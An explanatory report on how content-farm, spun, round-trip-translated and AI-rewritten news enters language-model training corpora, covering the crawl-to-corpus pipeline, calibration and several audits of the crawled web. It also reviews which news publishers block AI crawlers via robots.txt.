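# Content-farm and round-trip-translated news in training data, and what it does to the factual reliability of language models

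## What rewritten and round-trip-translated news is, and how it gets into training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge of the world from a pretraining corpus, a body of text, often trillions of words long, from which a model first learns to predict the next word. Most of that text comes from the open web, which contains many pages of rewritten news alongside original journalism. A rewritten news article restates another outlet's report without new reporting, whether a person or software reworded it. Much rewritten news comes from content farms, sites that publish large volumes of cheap articles, often reworked from other outlets, for advertising revenue or influence. One way to make it is round-trip translation, in which software translates an article into another language and back to produce a paraphrase.

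Such text could make a model state more falsehoods, or make it more confident than its accuracy justifies. Few researchers have studied the effect of rewritten news separately. Most have measured related categories, such as all machine-translated text, all AI-written text or state media, and a figure for one of these does not apply to another.

### How one report becomes many pages

The table below shows an invented news item copied in five ways. The original reads: Harbor inspector Grace Fielding fined Summit Ferries $48,000 on Tuesday for carrying 12 expired life rafts. "The crew knew, and nobody acted," she said.

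| Method | Resulting text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Identical to the original. | Only the byline and the web address. |
| Synonym spinning | Harbor inspector Grace Fielding fined Peak Ferries $48,000 on Tuesday for wearing 12 lapsed existence rafts. "The group knew, and nobody performed," she stated. | Fielding's name and the numbers survive. The company has a false name, the rafts are nonsense, and the quotation marks enclose words she never spoke. |
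| One-way machine translation | El inspector portuario Grace Fielding multó el martes a Summit Ferries con 48.000 dólares por llevar 12 balsas salvavidas caducadas. «La tripulación lo sabía y nadie actuó», dijo. | Names, numbers and sense survive. Spanish needs a gender for "inspector", and the software picked the masculine. |
| Round-trip translation | Port inspector Grace Fielding fined Summit Ferries $48,000 on Tuesday for carrying 12 expired lifeboats. "The crew knew about it and no one did anything," he said. | The English is fluent and the numbers are right. The rafts are now boats, Fielding is now a man, and the quotation is a paraphrase inside quotation marks. |
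| Rewriting by a language model | Summit Ferries faces a $48,000 penalty after harbor inspector Grace Fielding found 12 expired life rafts on its vessels. Fielding, a longtime advocate for passenger safety, said the crew knew of the problem but failed to act. | Names and numbers survive; the day and the exact quotation do not. The "longtime advocate" has no source. |

Real examples show much the same damage. Spun text is text that software has reworded, traditionally by swapping words for synonyms, so that it no longer matches its source. In the Scientific American opinion piece *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, the journalism professor Charles Seife traced an obituary on the news portal MSN, headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42", to a basketball site's "Brandon Hunter dead at 42", which itself closely resembled a story from the celebrity outlet TMZ.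 The spun version kept the player's name, draft year and career totals, but turned his 67 games into "67 video games" and his 17 points into "17 factors". Digits tend to survive unchanged because they have no synonyms. Names that contain ordinary words are more likely to be altered, as when another MSN article referred to General Motors as "Normal Motors".

Translation software has improved greatly but still has trouble with names, as *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) notes. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, give the example of the film *Night at the Museum*, whose Korean title means "The Museum is Alive". Translating either title literally into the other language gives the wrong title.

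*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast facts decay under repeated translation. Small language models translated 150 short BBC news articles from English into another language and back 100 times. After each round, the result was scored with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and has a judge model check each one, here against the original article. In one article, a load of slabs fell off a lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" that sum. By the tenth round a bus had received a $50,000 fine, and by the fiftieth the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, with only the digits unchanged from the original.

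With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as translator, the factuality score on news fell faster through Thai than through French, with average gradients of −0.018 and −0.004. Mistral 7B did worse on both. When Mohamed and colleagues reduced the randomness of Llama's output almost to zero on the French route, the score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. These are weak models by today's standards, and a content farm has little reason to translate an article 100 times, so the experiment is better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of its frequency. It did not test how training on these articles affects a model.

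Language models make a different sort of error, since they write well but can invent facts. Seife asked ChatGPT for an obituary of Hunter and received clean prose about a "Brandon Hunter Foundation" for underprivileged youth. The only sign he found of such a charity was an obituary on an apparent news site, which praised the same foundation in the mangled English of a spinner. Presumably someone had run a chatbot's invention through this older software. Fluent rewriting can also be accurate. A reporter at the technology site 404 Media paid a freelancer $365.63 to set up an automated news site that used ChatGPT to plagiarize others' work. It published 53 articles in one day, in perfect English and, as far as the reporter could tell, without errors.

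### The business, and how many sites are in it

Brown Brothers Media, a company that three Australian brothers founded in the early 2020s, offers the best view of the economics. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), an investigation for the online magazine Futurism, reports that the company bought established publications in fields like space travel, parenting or business and filled them with AI-generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. It started with its own brands, such as Ideapod and Hack Spirit, and bought more sites as it automated more of the work, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Before the software was good enough, gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and nearby countries wrote the cheap copy, according to a summary of the investigation in AV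 Club's *Read This*. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network, a figure that outsiders cannot easily check.

One of the sites it bought was Space Daily, which was more than three decades old and had an estimated ten million monthly page views. Tangermann (2026) found in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that "Dr. Katherine Chen", supposedly a former systems engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, did not exist. A colleague whom the site presented as a European Space Agency researcher did not exist either. The company conceded that before May 2026 its publications had used bylines "that did not identify real people". Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* that most of the company's traffic seemed to come from Google, and that its sites often filled the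 top of a Google News tab with many slight variations on one story. The company had halted publication by September 30.

Only part of this output is rewritten news. The Futurism reporters found plagiarism, but also fabricated reporting and made-up first-hand accounts, which do not rewrite existing articles. Anyone who tries to count such sites finds the same mixture.

NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sources, announced in March that it had identified 3,006 "AI Content Farm" sites, more than double the number a year earlier, and that 300 to 500 new ones were appearing each month. Detection software from Pangram Labs flags a site, and human analysts confirm it. A site qualifies if AI produces a substantial portion of its content, it does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote the articles. Five days later, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*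 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), on NewsGuard's public tracker, gave the same total, across 16 languages. It also required strong evidence that the content is published without significant human oversight.

None of these criteria concerns copying, so they include sites of original hoaxes written by a chatbot and exclude sites where people retype wire stories. The total also depends heavily on who is counting. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone by July 2026. Many of the articles that first caught his attention were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or paraphrases of real journalists' work. Fewer than 300 operators ran most of the sites.

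A count of sites cannot be converted into a share of training data, which can only be measured by sampling the corpus itself. Sites differ enormously in size, a crawler fetches only some of their pages, and filters delete most of what it fetches. Corpora also consist of documents and tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), not sites. Suppose that all 3,006 sites on NewsGuard's list published 30 articles a day for a year and that a crawler caught every one, about 33 million pages. That would be 0.013% of the 252.6 billion web documents that Dolma 3, the corpus documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), started from. Filtering and deduplication left 9.7 billion documents, so if every farm page had survived, the same count of sites would give a share of 0.34%, or 26 times as much. The dates also don't match, because Dolma 3's crawls end in December 2024 and more than half of the sites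 on NewsGuard's list were added after that.

### From crawl to corpus

The makers of the leading commercial models treat their data preparation methods as trade secrets, so the steps below come from open corpora. Their order varies somewhat between projects.

Collecting web text for training begins with a crawl, in which software follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web crawls maintained by a small nonprofit. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) stresses that this archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The crawler prioritizes domains that many other pages link to, some publishers block it, and the nonprofit deliberately does not curate the content. A company that buys a 30-year-old news site therefore probably also gets the site's place in the crawl, because the old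 links still point to it.

Text extraction then strips out the menus, advertisements and code, leaving plain text, usually without the publisher's web address. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that two dedicated extraction programs raised its main benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the ready-made text files Common Crawl supplies.

Next, a small classifier predicts the language of each page. To build the FineWeb corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*) kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. In the ferry example, this step would remove the Spanish version, which could still turn up in a Spanish corpus, but the round-trip version would pass as ordinary English.

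Rule-based filters run before or after that point. They discard addresses on blocklists of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition. In Dolma 3, the rules and the language check together removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The rules catch gibberish and boilerplate, but a grammatical article in the usual format passes them all, wherever its facts came from.

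Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. Reprinted articles are one intended target. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) lists them, along with templated pages and repeated crawls, as the main duplicates in Common Crawl. The Dolma 3 team first removed exact copies, which cut the pool by 67% to 12.8 billion documents. They then removed near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion, and finally trimmed passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus.

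Most teams use MinHash to find near-copies. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of words, reduces these to a short numerical signature, and groups documents whose signatures partly match. Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and targeted documents that were at least 75% similar. Because MinHash compares strings of words, it can miss two articles that report the same facts in different words. When it does find a group of near-copies, teams keep one. FineWeb's builders kept one at random, and Dolma 3's kept the one with the latest crawl date. Neither rule favors the outlet that did the reporting, so a content farm's copy can be kept while the original is removed.

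Many teams then apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document so that low-scoring ones can be removed. What counts as quality depends on the examples the classifier was trained on. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score well for educational value on a classifier trained on a larger language model's ratings. The score reflects whether a page is true only so far as true and false pages read differently.

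In the final step, mixing, the builders set the proportions of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of the tokens in the Dolma 3 training mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%. The Dolma 3 team also repeats web documents that score highly for quality, so a model could train on a polished rewrite more than once.

Four corpora built this way recur throughout the research:

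- C4 comes from a single 2019 crawl, which its makers cleaned mainly with simple rules, such as dropping lines that lack final punctuation.
- FineWeb holds 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls; its subset FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion.
- DCLM is the corpus of the DataComp-LM project. Its main training set, DCLM-Baseline, is the top-scoring 10% of a deduplicated pool, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it.
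- Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls plus papers, code and reference works, and supplied about 6 trillion tokens for the open Olmo 3 models.

Corpora derived from Common Crawl overlap a good deal. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu with other sources, and deduplication removed 11.6% of the tokens, mostly text shared by the three Common Crawl derivatives. A developer who merges several such corpora without deduplicating them trains the model on the same web page several times.

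### Accuracy, calibration and three ways to do harm

Factual accuracy is the share of a model's factual answers that are true. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence, stated or computed, matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. It can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is low on the answers it tends to get wrong.

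The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The model's accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. A second model with the same accuracy that gave 65% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong answers. Training data can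 therefore damage calibration without changing accuracy. The formula also ignores the direction of the gap, so a model that is underconfident by 20 points gets the same error as one that is overconfident by 20.

Rewritten news could affect these measures in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. The most obvious is that it contains false claims, which a model may learn and repeat. One of NewsGuard's examples is an AI content farm's claim that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer, though Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Other examples are the imaginary Brandon Hunter Foundation and the error about Inspector Fielding's sex.

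Degraded wording is a different problem. The spun obituary's "17 factors in a recreation" is a garbled but true statement that Hunter scored 17 points in a basketball game. A reader who knows the sport can work that out. For a model in training, the page is a poor example of how people write about basketball, and it only weakly links Hunter to the 17 points. The model might lose some fluency or fail to learn the fact, without learning anything false.

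Repetition also makes one source look like many. If 50 sites restate the ferry story, the corpus holds 51 pages based on one piece of reporting. If the original is right, the copies may help the model remember it. But if the inspector's office gave the wrong figure, or the first reporter misheard it, all 51 pages contain the same error, and a model trained on them could give the wrong answer as confidently as 51 independent reports would justify. This can happen even when the rewriting is good. The automated site that 404 Media commissioned was fluent and apparently accurate, but every article on it added another page with no new reporting.

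## How much of the crawled web is translated, machine-written or copied

Several research teams have sampled crawled text to estimate how much of it is machine-translated, AI-written or copied. Their main estimates range from under 2% to 57%, mostly because the teams counted different things. Some counted distinct sentences and others whole pages. Some sampled the raw crawl, while others sampled a corpus that had already been cleaned and deduplicated. None set out to measure rewritten news, so each figure is at best a proxy for how much of it there is.

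### Machine translation

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the largest source of tokens in the English corpus C4 was patents.google.com, where Google publishes machine translations of foreign patents. More than 10% of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English. This is an upper bound on the translated share, since many of those offices also accept translations alongside the original. The figure covers only that website, so it doesn't measure how much of C4 as a whole is translated.

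Dodge and colleagues could count these patents because Google discloses that it translates them, whereas content farms give no such notice. The patents had also passed C4's language check, which kept only pages that software rated at least 99% likely to be English.

The other audit, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), relied on human readers. Fifty-one volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in five public datasets. They marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all, and in datasets of paired sentences they also marked wrong translations. At least 15 collections had no usable text. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, 72.4% of the lines were correct when every language counted equally and 92.7% when each counted in proportion to its amount of text, so the errors were concentrated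 in languages with less text. Because fluent machine translations counted as correct, these percentages don't measure how much of the text was machine-translated.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for machine translation by measuring multi-way parallelism, the number of languages in which the same sentence appears. Human translators must be paid for each additional language, while software can add one at almost no cost, so a sentence that appears in ten languages is more likely to have been machine-translated than one that appears in two.

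Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots, gathered between December 2017 and February 2020. ccMatrix had been built with a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning in any language. Sentences in different languages were paired if their numbers were close. Thompson and colleagues went through the pairs from the best match to the worst and merged those that had a sentence in common. For instance, the English–Spanish pair "hello" and "hola" and the English–Portuguese pair "hello" and "olá" become one group of three. Removing duplicates left 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

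If mass translation is the work of software, sentences that appear in more languages should be translated worse. CometQE, a model that predicts how human raters would score a translation, gave an average of 74.5 points to sentences that existed in two languages and 68.3 to those in eight or more. The drop appeared in all eight translation directions tested. It also held for short and long sentences separately in the language pairs where this was checked. This is good evidence about the groups on average, but it cannot show whether software translated any single sentence.

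The 57% figure from Thompson and colleagues is a share of the translated sentences on the web, not of all sentences on the web. Their collection included only sentences that had a translation, and 57.1% of its 6.4 billion sentences belonged to groups of translations in three or more languages. To get closer to a share of all web sentences, they compared the collection with all the unique sentences in the same crawls, which they could do for 54 of the 90 languages. They found that 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French ones had at least one translation.

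The 9.4% includes originals as well as translations, and human translations as well as machine ones, so it is not the machine-translated share of English. If a content farm publishes an article in English and has software translate it into ten languages, the English sentences are counted too. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for 100 highly parallel English sentences on conversational topics. Most came from low-effort articles, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners, and none showed signs of translation into English. Each distinct sentence is counted once, however many pages it appears on, so the figure can't be converted into a share of pages or tokens. It also leaves out translations that the matching model missed, which happens more often in languages with little text online.

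Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. News and information made up 12.2% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 9.5% of those in eight or more, while conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% to 40.1%. This suggests that up to early 2020, mass translation was used more for advice columns than for news. Multiplying the news shares by the 9.4% of distinct English sentences that had a counterpart in another language suggests that about 1% of distinct English sentences were news or information with such a counterpart. That 1% would include sentences from the legitimate foreign-language editions of international broadcasters.

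This method would miss most round-trip translations. The rewriter has no reason to publish the intermediate version, so the English paraphrase usually has no foreign-language counterpart of its own. In the ferry example, the method could link the original report to its Spanish translation. If the round-trip version was close enough in meaning to be grouped with them, the last cleaning step would drop one of the two English versions, because it keeps only one sentence per language in each group.

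### Why small languages fare worst

Thompson and colleagues found that translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least. Part of the reason is that the same number of translated articles makes up a larger share of the text in a language that has less of it. If a content farm translated 10,000 articles into 50 languages, they would make up 0.003% of the English documents when added to the 365 million in C4. In Yiddish, where mC4 has about 60,600 pages from known native sources, they would make up 14% of the combined total.

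The Yiddish count comes from *MameLoshnLM*, by Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), who checked the corpus page by page before training a Yiddish model. They looked for web addresses with the Yiddish language code that seemed to belong to sites with many automatically generated language versions. They also ran a second language identifier over the whole collection and inspected hundreds of domains and sampled pages by hand. At least 29.8% of the pages appeared to be machine-translated, 42.2% came from validated native sources, and 21.9% were in Hebrew, which the corpus builders' software had mistaken for Yiddish. Without the Hebrew and a small unsorted remainder, the apparently machine-translated share is about 41%.

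This applies the idea of multi-way parallelism to pages instead of sentences, and it supports the claim that machine translation can make up a large part of a small language's web. The 29.8% is a minimum, because the count would miss translated pages with ordinary addresses. It covers only one language and includes every kind of page.

Ordinary businesses also produce machine-translated pages, because many install plug-ins that translate their sites automatically. The ParaCrawl team, which built another collection of translated text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules to filter out common plug-ins removed most of the sentence pairs it had scraped in low-resource languages. A hotel booking page machine-translated into Yiddish may teach a model bad Yiddish, but it is not rewritten news.

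### AI-written pages

All the crawls behind Thompson's figures predate ChatGPT. The most careful estimate for the period since comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 23.6% of crawlable pages in August 2026 (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from about 2% in December 2021.

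The estimate covers pages in Common Crawl with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which is around 58% of captured pages. A simple random sample would include very few pages from the most prominent sites, so Visokay and colleagues sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They included the whole top tier, sampled the other five separately, and weighted the results to match the actual mix of pages. They analyzed 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains, in 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026.

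Two AI-text detectors scored the English pages, and one of them also scored the rest. The team estimated the rate of false alarms from 30 crawls made before 2022, when the web had hardly any text from language models. The main detector, an open model from Pangram Labs, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The team estimated the rate of misses from test sets with known authorship. The detector caught 72% of the fully AI-written texts in one large English set, but only 36% in a set in other languages. The team then used a statistical model to correct the raw counts for both kinds of error.

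The estimate depends on an assumption about detector errors that the crawls cannot test. When a detector flags more pages after 2022, either there is more AI text or the detector has become worse at judging newer pages. The main version of the model lets the error rates shift once, after the early crawls, and then holds them fixed. Other versions that allowed the same shift and let AI use change over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. When a small pilot instead let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift was allowed. The large rise since 2022 is hard to attribute to detector error alone, but the estimate of "about one in four" is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

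The 23.6% estimate covers only text from modern language models. The early crawls already contained plenty of spun and machine-translated pages, since both techniques are much older than ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues treated almost any page the detectors flagged in those crawls as a false alarm, so their model largely subtracts the text, including news, that older software rewrote and the detectors picked up.

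They give no separate figure for news. Their breakdowns do show what kind of site accounts for most of the AI text:

| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Estimated share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Most-linked tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of domains | 27.5% |

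The two least-linked tiers account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021. They hold 99% of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. National news outlets are mostly in the middle tiers. So much of the AI text probably consists of small organizations describing themselves, and a chatbot-written page about roof repair counts the same as a content farm's article. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025. It found AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly at small local outlets.

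Like NewsGuard's criteria for AI content farms, these figures do not distinguish copied articles from original ones. They include original articles that a reporter asked a chatbot to tidy up.

The share of AI text in a corpus also depends on when its pages were crawled. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has recently grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, which implies that it was about 11% in January 2025. Dolma 3's newest crawls date from just before then, and most of the others predate ChatGPT, so AI text must have made up much less than 23.6% of its raw material. A corpus built today from the latest crawl would start with at least twice the share of AI text in Dolma 3's newest crawls.

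The estimated share of AI-written pages was 30.2% among pages of 300 words or more and about half that among shorter ones. Long pages supply most of the tokens in a corpus, so AI-written text could make up a larger share of tokens than the 23.6% estimated for pages. However, the team had to assume that the detectors miss AI text equally often at every length.

### Copied news

Only one of these audits started from known news articles and searched a corpus for copies. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) did this for China in the first of its six studies. The paper examines state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government scripts or selects and that many outlets reprint.

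Researchers compared two sets of source articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that combines mC4 with OSCAR, another cleaned derivative of Common Crawl. The first set held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. About 622,000 articles remained after cleaning. The Chinese part of CulturaX has 189 million documents and had already been deduplicated.

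To compare two documents, the team broke each into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the formula is:

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no five-word sequence in common. Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or above as a match. They set the threshold low because a crawled page often carries advertisements and other articles alongside the copied text. Two research assistants checked the threshold by reading a sample of pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

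As the ferry story shows, such a test is good at finding copied passages, unreliable for round-trip translation and nearly useless for thorough rewriting. The original's 24 words contain 20 five-word sequences. The round-trip version has 23 sequences and shares nine of them, because the translation left everything from "inspector" to "expired" unchanged. Its score is 9 / √(20 × 23), or 0.42, which is a match. The spun version shares only two sequences and scores 0.10. The language model's rewrite has the same content but shares no sequences, so it scores 0. If the page also held 200 unrelated words, a verbatim copy would still match at 0.30, but the round-trip version would drop to 0.13.

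With this test, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The same test with 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, a slightly larger set of sources, matched only 0.13% of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ran from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The overall rate can therefore hide much heavier copying on particular subjects. For example, the rate among pages about party congresses is a better guide to what a model learned about them than the overall rate.

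Most of the 3.1 million share sections of text with a state article rather than reprinting it, and many combine several pieces of content. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrasing explains more of the matches than the reprinting of whole scripts does. A city government's notice that uses the approved phrases could match without copying any news story, and to the extent that this happens, 1.64% overstates how much news is copied. But the 622,000 articles are a small part of what Chinese state media published in those years. When the team repeated the comparison with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main television news program, the match rate was consistently higher.

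### Where the copies sit

Waight and colleagues also checked which websites the matching documents came from. They compiled a list of 3,383 Chinese news sites, added government domains, and searched the documents' web addresses for them. Only 12.2% of the matches were on a listed site. The ten domains with the most matches together had about 21,000 of the 3.1 million, and they included the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Some documents in the corpus have no usable web address, and the list surely missed some outlets, so the true share on news and government sites is probably higher, though most of the copied text still seems to have been elsewhere.

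Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on listed sites, so an auditor who counted only pages from those sites would miss about seven-eighths of the matches. Deleting every listed site would leave those missed documents in the corpus and remove much unrelated text. The listed sites held 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. If the overall match rate of 1.64% applies, about 2.6% of the documents on listed sites were matches (12.2% × 1.64% ÷ 7.64%), which makes a page on a listed site only about 1.6 times as likely to match as the average page.

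Lists of content farms probably have the same weakness. NewsGuard's list could help an auditor find pages on the listed sites, but not copies of their articles on unlisted sites. The Chinese result may not carry over exactly, since few publishers elsewhere can standardize their phrasing across a whole country. But sites copy text from each other in any language, and a web address shows only where the crawler found the text.

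### Comparing the figures

The table sets out what each team counted and how it relates to rewritten news.

| Audit | What it counted | Main figure | What it is a proxy for | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues | Patents in C4 (2019 crawl) | Over 10% from offices that require another language | Machine translation into English on one site | Sites that do not disclose translation |
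| Kreutzer and colleagues | Lines of text in 205 single-language collections | mC4: 72.4% correct with languages weighted equally, 92.7% weighted by size | Unusable or mislabeled text | Fluent machine translation counts as correct |
| Thompson and colleagues | Distinct sentences (2017–2020 crawls) | 9.4% of English and 17.5% of French have a translation | Mass machine translation between languages | Round-trip translation; originals count too |
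| Katz and colleagues | Pages in the Yiddish part of mC4 | At least 29.8% machine-translated | Machine translation into one small language | Translated pages with ordinary web addresses |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of 500 or more characters (August 2026 crawl) | 23.6% AI-written or AI-edited | Any use of a language model in writing | Human copying and older rewriting software |
| Waight and colleagues | Documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, after deduplication | 1.64% share passages with state-coordinated media | Verbatim copying of one government's news and phrasing | Thorough rewording; all other news |

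These shares cannot be added together because they have different denominators and the categories overlap. For example, a Chinese state article that a chatbot translated for a content farm could count as both machine-translated and AI-written. A high figure in the table also does not imply a high share of rewritten news. The 23.6% mostly covers pages that are not news, while the 1.64% covers news but misses nearly all reworded copies.

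None of the six audits measures spun or round-trip-translated news in C4, FineWeb, DCLM or Dolma 3. An auditor could measure it by adapting the approach of Waight and colleagues, starting with a dated set of original reports, such as a news agency's stories, and searching a corpus for later pages that give the same facts in different words. Matching by meaning, as in ccMatrix, would find more of these pages than matching five-word sequences. It would also match articles by reporters who covered the event independently, so people would still have to read a sample of the matches and judge which contain new reporting.

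## Which news sites crawlers may still read

Since 2023, many news publishers have told crawlers from AI companies and Common Crawl not to fetch their pages. Reputable outlets do this far more often than misinformation sites, so new crawls could contain less original reporting and a larger share of other material, including rewritten copies of the missing articles.

### What robots.txt does

A website posts its rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a plain text file in its top-level folder. The format dates from 1994. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not fetch. Two lines are enough to bar GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, from a whole site:

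```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

To block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, a site must name it in robots.txt unless the site bars all crawlers. A publisher can therefore block OpenAI's crawler and still have its articles end up in Common Crawl, or the reverse.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Under the formal standard, *RFC 9309*, crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the rules. But TollBit, which sells publishers tools for managing AI bots, found that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed explicit robots.txt rules, according to Digiday.

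Companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply when a user's question prompts the visit, while Anthropic says all its bots follow it. These visits are for retrieval, and the text they fetch does not necessarily enter a training corpus.

### Who bars AI crawlers

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for political bias and accuracy. The team fetched each site's robots.txt file from seven locations around the world and looked for rules on 63 AI crawlers.

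Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI crawler. Misinformation sites are also more likely to lack a valid file. If every working site without one is counted as open, the figures fall to 58% and 7%.

Old copies of the files in the Internet Archive show that the gap is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler. That share reached half by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rules on CCBot matter most for open corpora. By May 2025, 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites barred it. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running count of about 500 publishers by the news industry's technical standards body, gives a similar figure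 of 41.3%.

Outlets of middling reliability are much more like the misinformation sites than the reliable ones in how often they block crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who also used Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, checked 3,668 outlets and found that 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

Popularity could explain part of this, since busy sites have more staff and more to protect. Of the thousand most visited websites of any kind, 25.2% bar GPTBot, against 10.6% of the top million. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues therefore compared the traffic ranks of the reputable and misinformation sites that barred an AI crawler. The distributions were similar down to about rank 10,000 and separated after that, so they concluded that popularity alone does not determine a site's rules. But this comparison leaves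 out the sites that bar no AI crawlers, so it doesn't show how often equally popular sites of each type bar them. Of the 14 misinformation sites in the top 10,000 that the team could reach, four barred an AI crawler, which is three times the rate for misinformation sites in general but less than half the rate for reputable ones. With only 14 sites this is weak evidence, but it suggests that popularity accounts for some of the gap.

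Robots.txt files also make misinformation sites look more open than they are. A server can refuse to send a page to a crawler (active blocking). To test for this, the team requested each homepage under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and under a neutral name before and after as a control. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused ClaudeBot (24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites). Fewer refused Anthropic-AI, at 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites.

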